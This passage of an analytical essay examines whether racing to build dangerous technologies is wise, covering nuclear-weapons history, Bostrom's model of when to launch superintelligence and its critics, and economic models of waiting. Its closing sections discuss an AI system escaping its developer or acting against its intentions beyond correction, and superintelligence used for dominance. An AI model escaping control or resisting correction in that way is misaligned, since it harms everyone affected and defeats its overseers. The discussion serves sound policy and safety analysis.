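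*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), a warning to people who think they are in an AI race, argues that the race with Germany to build a fission bomb was largely an illusion. By early 1942 Germany faced a long war and severe shortages. The army decided that uranium research would not affect the war's outcome soon enough and handed it to a civilian ministry. In June Hitler decided against a full bomb project. His advisers expected it to take three or four years and to use materials and workers that arms production needed. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, also could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The United States began its largest effort to build the bomb at about the time Germany gave up.

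Belfield concludes that the scientists' advocacy mainly made nuclear weapons arrive earlier, perhaps by a decade. He thinks international control might have had a better chance if nobody had built them until after Stalin died in 1953. His point about Stalin is plausible, but the decade is a guess. Physicists in Britain calculated in 1940 that one could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, so the idea did not depend on the United States racing to build one. It is less clear which government would have paid to build the bomb in peacetime.

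His second case is the "missile gap". Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning them out "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, feared a surprise attack that would destroy most of the American bomber fleet and leave the United States unable to retaliate. When he learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviets had, he was struck that their leaders could have built many more. They had passed up their only chance to gain the advantage he feared, which made it hard to believe that they were planning to conquer the world as Hitler had.

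Belfield estimates that the American response brought the build-up of long-range missiles forward by about five years. The United States did not slow down after learning of the Soviet weakness. It revealed what it knew in a public speech in October 1961, just after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. Belfield thinks the Soviet leaders probably took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

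One good objection from a reader of the essay was that Belfield was judging the decisions with hindsight. The reader argued that scientists in Germany had discovered fission and a German nuclear monopoly would have been a disaster, so even a modest chance of one justified a large effort to get there first. Belfield mostly accepts this. He thinks the atomic scientists were "arguably right" on what they knew in 1939, and that the missile programme was defensible around 1957. But he complains that better information could have corrected the beliefs behind both programmes within a few years, and that the programmes continued even after it arrived.

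The other objection was that Belfield had chosen cases in which the fear turned out to be mistaken. He also mentions the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers but it actually had about 30. But he notes that the United States once expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a fission bomb, and it took four years. Belfield agrees that his essay cannot show which mistake is more common. He meant it as a warning to check whether a rival is really racing.

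Secrecy makes it harder to check whether a race is necessary. After September 1939, German physicists' silence could have meant a large bomb project or ordinary wartime secrecy. The Allies' secrecy kept useful results from Germany, but it also kept most Allied scientists from judging whether their bomb project was still necessary.

### Why so few people left

Rotblat at first kept silent about fission, but fear of a German bomb led him to break that silence, and he later joined the Manhattan Project. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to go home to Britain. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason. In Ellsberg's account, which Belfield quotes, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

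One of Belfield's readers points out that the evidence that convinced Rotblat was available to the others at Los Alamos, the laboratory where they were designing the bomb. The reader suggests that people who have invested heavily in a project are reluctant to leave it, even when their original reason for joining no longer holds. The others also had less pressure to decide, because they didn't hear Rotblat's reasons. And the ongoing war with Japan could provide a new reason to finish the bomb.

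Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, stopped the petition from reaching him. The Manhattan Project scientists had very little control over the result, though people who join a dangerous project often expect that taking part will give them some.

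### The committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949. Teller and several other scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing the "Super", a bomb that would use a fission explosion to ignite the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that the United States would become a second-class power if it did not have its own.

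The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, what it should do about the hydrogen bomb. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build it, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. They also recommended more work on fission weapons, including "boosted" ones, which use a small amount of fusion fuel to make the fission explosion more efficient.

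The committee objected to a bomb with no upper limit on its power. It expected this bomb, the Super, to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a fission bomb and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The devastated area is roughly proportional to the energy raised to the power 2/3, so 1,000 times the energy devastates about 100 times the area. A hundred fission bombs on separate targets could therefore devastate as much land as one Super of the largest size considered. This supports the committee's claim that the existing stockpile would be adequate for retaliation, even if the Soviet Union used a Super first.

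The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. They thought building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same. They also thought that renouncing it would set an example and help limit "the totality of war", and that humanity would be better off without a demonstration that such a bomb could work.

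Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that if a country cheated, others could probably detect its tests, and the United States could retaliate with the fission bombs it already had. In 1954 Fermi testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Oppenheimer testified that year that even the majority's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent (Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*).

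The proposed pledge was easier to verify than most bans on research. The committee thought theoretical work could not settle whether the Super was possible, so someone would have to build one and explode it. A country could study the problem in secret, but it could not finish the discovery without a test that others would probably notice. Szilard's pact did not have this advantage, because physicists could measure the neutrons from fission in an ordinary laboratory.

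On 31 January 1950 Truman told the Commission to continue work on the Super. Four days earlier Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed in writing to spying for the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the Fuchs case definitely influenced Truman's second directive, issued six weeks after the first, to pursue an all-out programme. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

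### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later argued that the committee's advice would have been safe to follow. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, began with what each country actually tested:

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First Super, not a practical weapon |
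| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | A few hundred kilotons | Partly fusion, not a Super |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Super that could readily be adapted for aircraft |
| 23 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet Super | A few megatons | Super |

The American Institute of Physics, in *The Hydrogen Bomb*, counts Joe 4 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which makes the American lead about nine months. York does not, because the device was no more powerful than the largest American fission bomb and got much of its energy from fission. He puts the lead at three years.

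York then imagined two histories in which the United States follows the committee's advice and the Soviet Union ignores American restraint. In both, the Soviet Union still tests Joe 4 in August 1953. The United States already has a fission bomb at least as powerful, so it is not at a disadvantage. But it detects that the Soviet bomb used fusion and starts its own all-out programme.

The United States actually tested Mike 32 months after Truman's second directive. Thirty-two months from August 1953 would be April 1956. York thought better computers and the results from boosted bombs might save some time, so he put the first American Super between September 1955 and April 1956. In his "worst plausible" history, the Soviet Union tests its first Super in November 1955, as it actually did. One side might be a few months ahead, but he thought this would hardly matter, because turning a prototype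 into a large arsenal takes much longer and the United States had more capacity to produce weapons.

York thought the Soviet test would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have had Mike to learn from. The actual Mike test showed them that a much better design was possible, and its fallout may have given them clues. The delay would also have given Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, more time to agree on a limit. York thought the chance of such an agreement was much less than even, but worth some risk.

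It is still uncertain how much Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, too little evidence has been declassified to settle how they arrived at the crucial design. If they worked it out independently, American restraint would have delayed them less than York expected, though his worst case allows for this.

York's dates for an American Super are less certain. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that made it practical while preparing a test in 1951, and York assumes that somebody would have found it about as quickly in a programme that began in 1953. But it is hard to predict when someone will have such an idea. If it had taken two years longer, only the Soviet Union would have had a Super during that time, and York's case would have depended on fission bombs being enough to deter it. They probably were, since in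 1955 the United States had about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In a recollection quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have continued their own work in either case, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake.

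The history of biological weapons supports him. Joy cited the American decision to give them up as an example of successful unilateral restraint. But the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were cheating, and Belfield reports that it then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Soviet Union also started its high-priority hydrogen bomb programme at about the same time as the United States did, so it was not just reacting to Truman's decision.

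Sakharov's recollection is a strong objection to the majority's hope that the United States could lead by example, but a much weaker one to York, who already assumes in both of his histories that the Soviet Union keeps working on the bomb anyway. The recollection also does not settle whether a pledge like Fermi and Rabi's would have worked, since that depended on detecting tests and being able to retaliate rather than on trust. Sakharov was also a scientist, not one of the leaders whose reaction he was describing, and those leaders changed when Stalin died in 1953.

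### What the record says about racing

The case for racing depends first on having a rival who is trying to make the discovery and can succeed. It was reasonable to believe this of Germany in 1939, but it stopped being true in 1942. The Soviet Union was such a rival in the race for the hydrogen bomb, but not in missiles in the late 1950s. In York's account, most American atomic scientists correctly expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a fission bomb, but officials forgot the estimate or never heard it. These cases show no consistent bias to correct for, so a government that races needs to keep checking whether it has such a rival, and must be able to stop if it no longer does.

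The second premise, that the rival would do more harm, is the easiest to accept in Hitler's case. But the United States, which won the race, is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and it used them against Japan rather than Germany. Alexander and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) both point out that the West did little to exploit its later monopoly. There is no comparable evidence about Hitler or Stalin, since neither ever had a monopoly.

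Neither bomb supports the premise that the winner will keep control of the technology for a long time. The American monopoly on fission bombs lasted four years, and the lead in hydrogen bombs lasted three. Racing also helped the rival catch up through espionage. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, the Soviet department for atomic espionage had about 10,000 pages of reports after the war, mostly classified American ones. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. A short lead could still have been decisive in 1945 if the rival had been Germany and the war had still been going on.

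The remaining premise, that racing does not itself make a catastrophe much more likely, is the hardest to test. The arms race led to the Cuban missile crisis, and Kennedy later put the odds that the crisis would end in war at between one in three and even. Sakharov thought the balance of nuclear terror might have helped prevent a third world war. Both could be right, since the same weapons might make war less likely in most years but far more destructive if it happened.

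The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the arms race was safe. Suppose someone starts out thinking the race was equally likely to have been safe or to have carried a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. Survival was certain in the first case and had a two-in-three chance in the second, so learning that the world survived should raise her confidence that the race was safe only from 50% to 60%. To learn much more, she would need to observe many similar arms races, and there has been only one.

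The effects of restraint are just as hard to judge. Nobody knows what Joliot would have done if Fermi had supported Szilard's first letter, or how Stalin would have answered an offer to ban the hydrogen bomb. The United States could have made that offer in 1950 while continuing its theoretical work, and even a refusal would have been some evidence about Soviet intentions.

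## Whether sooner is safer than later

Some people want a dangerous discovery to come early even if no rival is close to it. They may fear that waiting would make its arrival more sudden or leave people with too little experience of weaker versions. Others want the technology soon because it could save lives or reduce other dangers. These arguments would still apply if every country cooperated.

### Overhang

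Waiting can build up an overhang of unused potential, such as idle hardware or untried methods. Suppose governments stop laboratories from training larger AI systems for six years, while chipmakers double the computing power per dollar every two years. When the pause ends, a laboratory can buy eight times as much computing power for the same money. Without the pause, the increase would have come in steps, and people could have adjusted to each one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern it.

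Less unused potential builds up during a pause if governments also limit chip production. If they still had control when the pause ended, they could let laboratories use that potential gradually. The argument applies only to technologies that have weaker and stronger versions. Biologists who refuse to make a mirror bacterium while the enabling work continues are building up an overhang too, but making the organism early would not help, because the first one would already carry the full danger.

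Christiano used the argument to defend work on training AI with people's ratings. He thought that without this method, people would underestimate AI for longer, and the change would be more abrupt when they found out. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is progress, since it means discovering capabilities sooner. It added that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe in which model, so a method that is harmless in one generation may be dangerous in the next. Shah answered that Christiano had never denied that closing an overhang is progress, and had argued that such progress has a good effect as well as a bad one.

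Another commenter on Conjecture's post suggested that closing an overhang is clearly good if somebody would almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early wouldn't speed up further progress. The impressive results must not attract more investment, and having longer to work with the better systems must not lead to extra discoveries. The overhang must also not be the last barrier to dangerous AI.

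The commenter's example of a clearly good case is a button that completes half of the remaining research at once and then pauses research. If dangerous AI is ten years away, pressing the button produces five years of progress immediately and then none for five years, after which research resumes at its old pace. Dangerous AI still arrives in ten years, but people have five extra years to study the more capable systems.

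Real laboratories have no such button, and the second condition is hard to meet because impressive results attract money. The choice is then between a smaller jump and more time. Suppose a sudden jump would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, and closing the overhang now would lower this to 20% but bring the danger forward by a year. If a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk, waiting lowers it to 27%, so closing the overhang is better. If closing it would lower the risk only to 28%, waiting is better. The commenter thought the lost time usually matters more, and Shah objected that the commenter had given no argument for this.

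### Learning from small accidents

People often respond more to harm they can see than to warnings. This is a reason to allow weak versions of a dangerous technology early, so that people learn from accidents to take precautions while the accidents are still small.

One reply to Conjecture makes this case with a game. A heavy pendulum hangs in a room, with a blue button on one wall and a red button, slightly lower, on the opposite wall. The player wins $1 million if the pendulum hits the blue button within ten minutes, and nothing if it hits the red button first or time runs out. The pendulum is too heavy to lift, so she has to swing it, which takes it towards both buttons. She can keep it under control if she swings it carefully from the start, but if she waits until the last minute, she may push too hard and hit the red button.

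The reply cites the image generator Stable Diffusion as a real example. Its developers released it openly, and people began to take the problem of faked images more seriously. The release carried little risk, according to the reply.

A commenter agreed that the best plan would be to allow every kind of harmful use until just before AI got out of control, then stop and apply the lessons. But nobody knows where that point is, and the commenter doubted that people could coordinate well enough to stop there.

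Whether early accidents make people safer overall depends on how likely each one is to be catastrophic. Suppose the final technology carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and five accidents would frighten governments into measures that reduce it to 20%. If each accident has a 5% chance of being catastrophic itself, the total risk is about 38%, which is still lower than the 50% risk without the accidents. At a 15% chance per accident, the total rises to about 65%, and people would be safer without them.

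The game also favours swinging because the player gets nothing whether she hits the red button or stands still, so any gamble is worth taking. People deciding about AI already have something to lose. The game would resemble their situation only if waiting were about as bad as a catastrophe, and people disagree about whether it is.

### The climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that preventing small accidents can be harmful. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling. They say it would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from much higher would kill her.

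They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

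The conclusion is that we should not provide the safety measures, though Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle rather than a recommendation. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because those precautions do not make scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time.

The argument can hold even if good safety measures might prevent a failure altogether. Suppose a failure now would do 1 unit of damage and a failure later would do 100. Safety measures that otherwise only postpone the failure are then worthwhile only if they also bring the chance of the later one below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and equipment and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while doing damage doesn't require such precision. They also reject the hope that AI itself will keep safety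 ahead of danger. Even if AI's power to protect grows as fast as its power to harm, each will sometimes be ahead, and a brief lead for harm does more damage the later it comes.

The argument is weaker for total harm than for the first failure. The climber's first fall ends her climb, but an AI company may resume work after an accident. Suppose that without safety measures an early failure kills 10,000 people and a later one kills 10 million, and that safety measures prevent only the early one. If the early failure has no effect on the later one, the safety measures save 10,000 lives. If it frightens people enough to reduce the chance of the later failure by more than one in a thousand, allowing it saves lives on average. But the safety measures might also reduce the chance of the later failure, and by more than the accident would, so the case against them depends on people learning more from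 accidents than from safety research.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar example, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack will be a bigger one, but saving it is obviously right if the town and the city will be destroyed anyway. They reply that later AI disasters are less certain than the later attacks in this example, and that an early disaster might prevent some of them. But this reply is hard to reconcile with their confidence that safety cannot succeed. If the worst disaster is uncertain, better safety measures may help prevent it.

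The argument also compares only climbing with chalk and climbing without it, leaving out the option of telling the climber to come down. If she is certain to fall, coming down is the best advice. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since the climber might grab them as she falls. The useful distinction is between safety measures like chalk, which mainly allow developers to build something more powerful, and measures like handles, which also limit the damage when something goes wrong.

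### Saving the people now alive

Even without a rival or an overhang, people will die because of a delay if the technology would have saved them. Bostrom makes this argument about superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that shared our goals to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

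He deliberately counts only the interests of people now alive, leaving out the future generations that extinction would prevent. He also sets aside unusual considerations such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

His simplest model has two options, launching now or never launching. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

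(1 − p) × life expectancy with superintelligence > life expectancy without it

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching is then better than not launching as long as the chance of immediate death is below about 97%. Even a 50% chance would leave an average of 700 years. If superintelligence extended remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

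Nobody has to choose between now and never, however, and waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom's next model gives people a yearly death rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The risk of the launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

if this is positive, and immediately otherwise.

For example, suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At first, research lowers the risk at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year. During the wait, each person has a 2.5% chance a year of dying from something else. These deaths count against waiting only in the 80% of cases in which the launch would have succeeded, so they lower each person's chance of survival by about 2 percentage points a year. Waiting is therefore slightly better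 at first. Its benefit shrinks as the risk falls, and after about eight months, when the risk is almost 19%, launching becomes the better choice.

The formula implies that people should launch as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), wherever it started. These are the thresholds and waits for some sample values:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
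|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A reader noticed that a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4. The model recommends the longest waits when safety research is slow but still useful. Waits are shorter when research is very fast, because people soon have what they need, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. So if research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

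The results depend heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. The waits also get somewhat longer if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and shorter if life after the launch is much better than life now.

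### Why Bostrom wants speed first and a pause later

The models so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to progress fastest just after someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence), because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI is built. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. It falls more slowly for five years after that, and then by 2% a year.

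On these numbers, the first sixteen months with the finished system cut the risk almost in half. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take nearly thirteen years. It therefore makes sense to be, in Bostrom's words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. If people can control only the pause between AGI's arrival and its launch, they should wait about nine months and then launch with a risk of about 9%. If they can also bring AGI forward, they should build it immediately and pause for sixteen months. They then launch four and a half years sooner, with a risk of about 10%. If the initial risk is 80%, however, bringing AGI forward is a mistake even in this model.

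The plan depends on developers being able to pause before launch. If they hurry to AGI and competition then forces them to launch at once, the risk is 20%, compared with about 15% if they had taken the full five years and launched without a pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a sixteen-month pause would need its competitors to agree. He also assumes that progress would be rapid during the pause, which nobody can check before the system exists.

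He also considers tests that a system is more likely to fail the more dangerous it is. Developers should then launch early if the tests go well and wait if they do not, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing extends the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The tests he models are crude. They can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to stop when the results are bad.

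### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to counting only people now alive. Much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom answered similar criticism by saying that he does not endorse counting only living people as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and that governments act more in line with it than with equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

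A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much the restriction matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait eleven years to launch instead of eight months. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, and people alive today would still live more than 1,000 years on average. But about a quarter of them would die of ordinary causes before the launch.

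The change is larger if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Ordinary deaths then no longer count against waiting, and only state risks to the whole species do. In an earlier model that Bostrom cites, people should launch once another year of safety progress would no longer reduce the launch risk enough to make up for the background danger. If that danger is h a year and safety progress cuts the launch risk by a fraction r each year, this happens when the launch risk falls to h/(h + r). With h at 0.1% and r at 10%, the threshold is just under 1%. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, people would wait about 29 years.

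Häggström also complains that Bostrom measures wellbeing instead of asking what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Similarly, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit points out that a count of life-years leaves out things existing people want, such as the world's survival. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents and the old care about their children. That may be right for relatives now alive, but it does not cover a wish for there to be people in 200 years.

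Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss consent. In reply to a related criticism, Bostrom said that one can analyse the effects of a choice without settling who should make it. He also acknowledges that the best launch date differs between people, since those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A vote would stop a company from deciding for everyone, though people's interests would still conflict.

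The conflict is clearest in a footnote, where Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of the population that the launch kills. His simple rule would then approve of certainly killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is slightly more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous. An average doesn't distinguish a risk that everyone shares from a benefit that some people gain through others' deaths. The model also treats no outcome as worse than death, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI's owners use it to enslave everyone else.

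Another complaint is that the paper barely models other routes to longer life. Bostrom includes a version in which death rates fall sharply by the time AGI arrives, and accepts that effective anti-ageing treatment could justify a much longer wait. But he never estimates how likely such treatment is, so most of his results assume it will not come. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the example with a 20% risk would rise from eight months to six and a half years. When readers raised this, Bostrom agreed that better medicine, or a reliable way to freeze and revive people, would be a reason to go more slowly. But he thought anti-ageing research had been slow so far, and that few people would choose to be frozen even if the technology worked.

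Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and an attempt to delay it might drive the work into military or secret programmes, discredit later warnings, or become a permanent ban. Häggström regards such caveats as a way of avoiding responsibility, since Bostrom can fall back on them whenever someone objects to the apparent recommendation. Häggström has a point about the presentation, because Bostrom's comparison with surgery omits the qualification that it considers only people now alive, and the slogan about the harbour sounds like advice. In one version of the paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, and in another only "plausible". "Plausible" suits the evidence better, because the conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400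 years and on the speed of safety research.

### How economists treat waiting

Economists have also studied when a dangerous technology is worth its risks, and they reach different answers. Bostrom summarises a model by Charles Jones (2024), in which a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

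For example, suppose AI raises living standards by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life at today's standard is worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, by which time living standards have risen about 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the chance of extinction has reached about 4%. Few people could say which assumption describes them better. In the part of Jones's model closest to Bostrom's, AI also reduces death rates, and the planner accepts much more risk because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption.

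Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, in a paper he later developed with Philip Trammell, that faster growth can make long-run survival more likely even if it raises near-term risk. He thinks we may be in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth therefore ends the time of perils sooner.

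Suppose the world has to pass through three stages of technology that last 20 years each, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. The total risk is about 13%. If technology develops twice as fast, each stage lasts 10 years and the total is about 7%. Faster development lowers the total only if the danger is a state risk, where the yearly risk depends on the stage and not on how fast technology develops. Speed does not reduce step risks, and it makes them worse if people need time to prepare.

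In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommend adopting a transformative technology gradually, because people learn about its harms over time. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but people also have more to lose if they adopt it before they understand it.

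Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 2 a year, but has a 20% chance of causing irreversible harm of 100 if everyone adopts it. The expected harm from adopting it at once is 20. If a small trial would show within five years whether the technology is harmful, waiting for the result would forgo at most 10 in benefits, so it is better to wait. If the trial would take fifteen years, or could not reveal the harm at all, there would be little reason to wait. With easy nukes or a mirror bacterium, even a small trial could cause the catastrophe.

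These answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the danger during a year of waiting. In Jones's model, the danger comes from running the AI, so a year without it is safe but poorer. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, a year of waiting is another year in a dangerous condition. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, it is a year in which people learn how harmful the technology is. Bostrom's model combines the last two, since people die while they wait but the launch gets safer. Anyone applying one of these models to a real technology therefore has to say what people would do with the extra time and how much that would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

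## Whether the winner of an AI race would control what it built

The case for racing assumes that whoever builds a technology first can control it. That was true of the fission bomb, whose designers worried that it might fail or ignite the atmosphere, but not that it would choose its own target. AI companies are trying to build systems that make plans and carry them out with little supervision, and such a system might not do what its owner wants.

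A hostile government might build an obedient superintelligence and use it to dominate other countries. The comparison with a weapon largely holds for this kind of misuse, and building superintelligence first may protect people. But any developer might also lose control of its AI and be unable to correct or stop it when it acts against the developer's intentions. If this happens to the country that wins the race, winning will only have made the disaster happen sooner.

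How much it matters who wins therefore depends on how likely each side is to lose control. Suppose a rival in full control of a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, and a more careful side 5% of the time. Suppose also that losing control is always a catastrophe. These are the total risks for some sample values:

| Careful side loses control | Rival loses control | Risk if careful side wins | Risk if rival wins | Difference |
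|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 70% | 17.5 points |
| 90% | 90% | 90.5% | 94% | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 60% | 24% | 76% | 52 points |

There is less reason to care who wins if both sides are equally bad at keeping control. If the careful side is much better at it, as in the last row, the danger of losing control is a further reason to want that side to win. Much of the disagreement about an AI race is about how large this difference is.

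### The Trojan horse race

On her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace describes several cities that are each hauling a large wooden horse through their gates. A horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Each city hurries because its enemies are hauling in horses too, and it fears what those enemies will do with the contents.

Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may be playing as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for checkers, their strategy is badly mistaken. Similarly, companies' rush to build AI does not show that rushing is their best move, even if they are selfish. People cite the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Grace points out that both justifications require the incentives of a race, not just the behaviour.

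Soldiers hidden in a rival's Trojan horse might sack only the rival's city, but an AI that escaped from its developer could harm every country. If the rival will haul in its horse regardless, leaving one's own outside removes only part of the danger. Suppose each horse has a 30% chance of holding soldiers who would attack both cities. If the two chances are independent, the total risk is 51%, and refusing one horse lowers it to 30%. But if the horses come from the same workshop, and either both hold soldiers or neither does, the risk is 30% with one horse or two, so a city that refuses its horse gives up the treasure without becoming safer. AI developers use similar methods, so their failures may be closely related, which strengthens the case for racing, provided that the rival really won't stop.

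Each of Grace's horses also holds either treasure or soldiers, while real AI may bring both large benefits and frequent accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that reaching advanced AI first would only begin a longer contest over who gains the most from it after subtracting the damage it does. If the winner gains 100 a year but loses 60 to accidents, and a country that starts two years later gains the same but loses only 40, their total net gains will be equal six years after the winner started. Jackson's argument would not apply if the winner used its two-year lead to stop the other country from progressing, which people who favour racing expect superintelligence to make possible.

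### The argument for being first

In his 2024 case for racing, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring dominance, and he wanted that dominance to go to a country whose constitution lets different values flourish. Katzke and Futerman quote a similar argument that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, made the same year. Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

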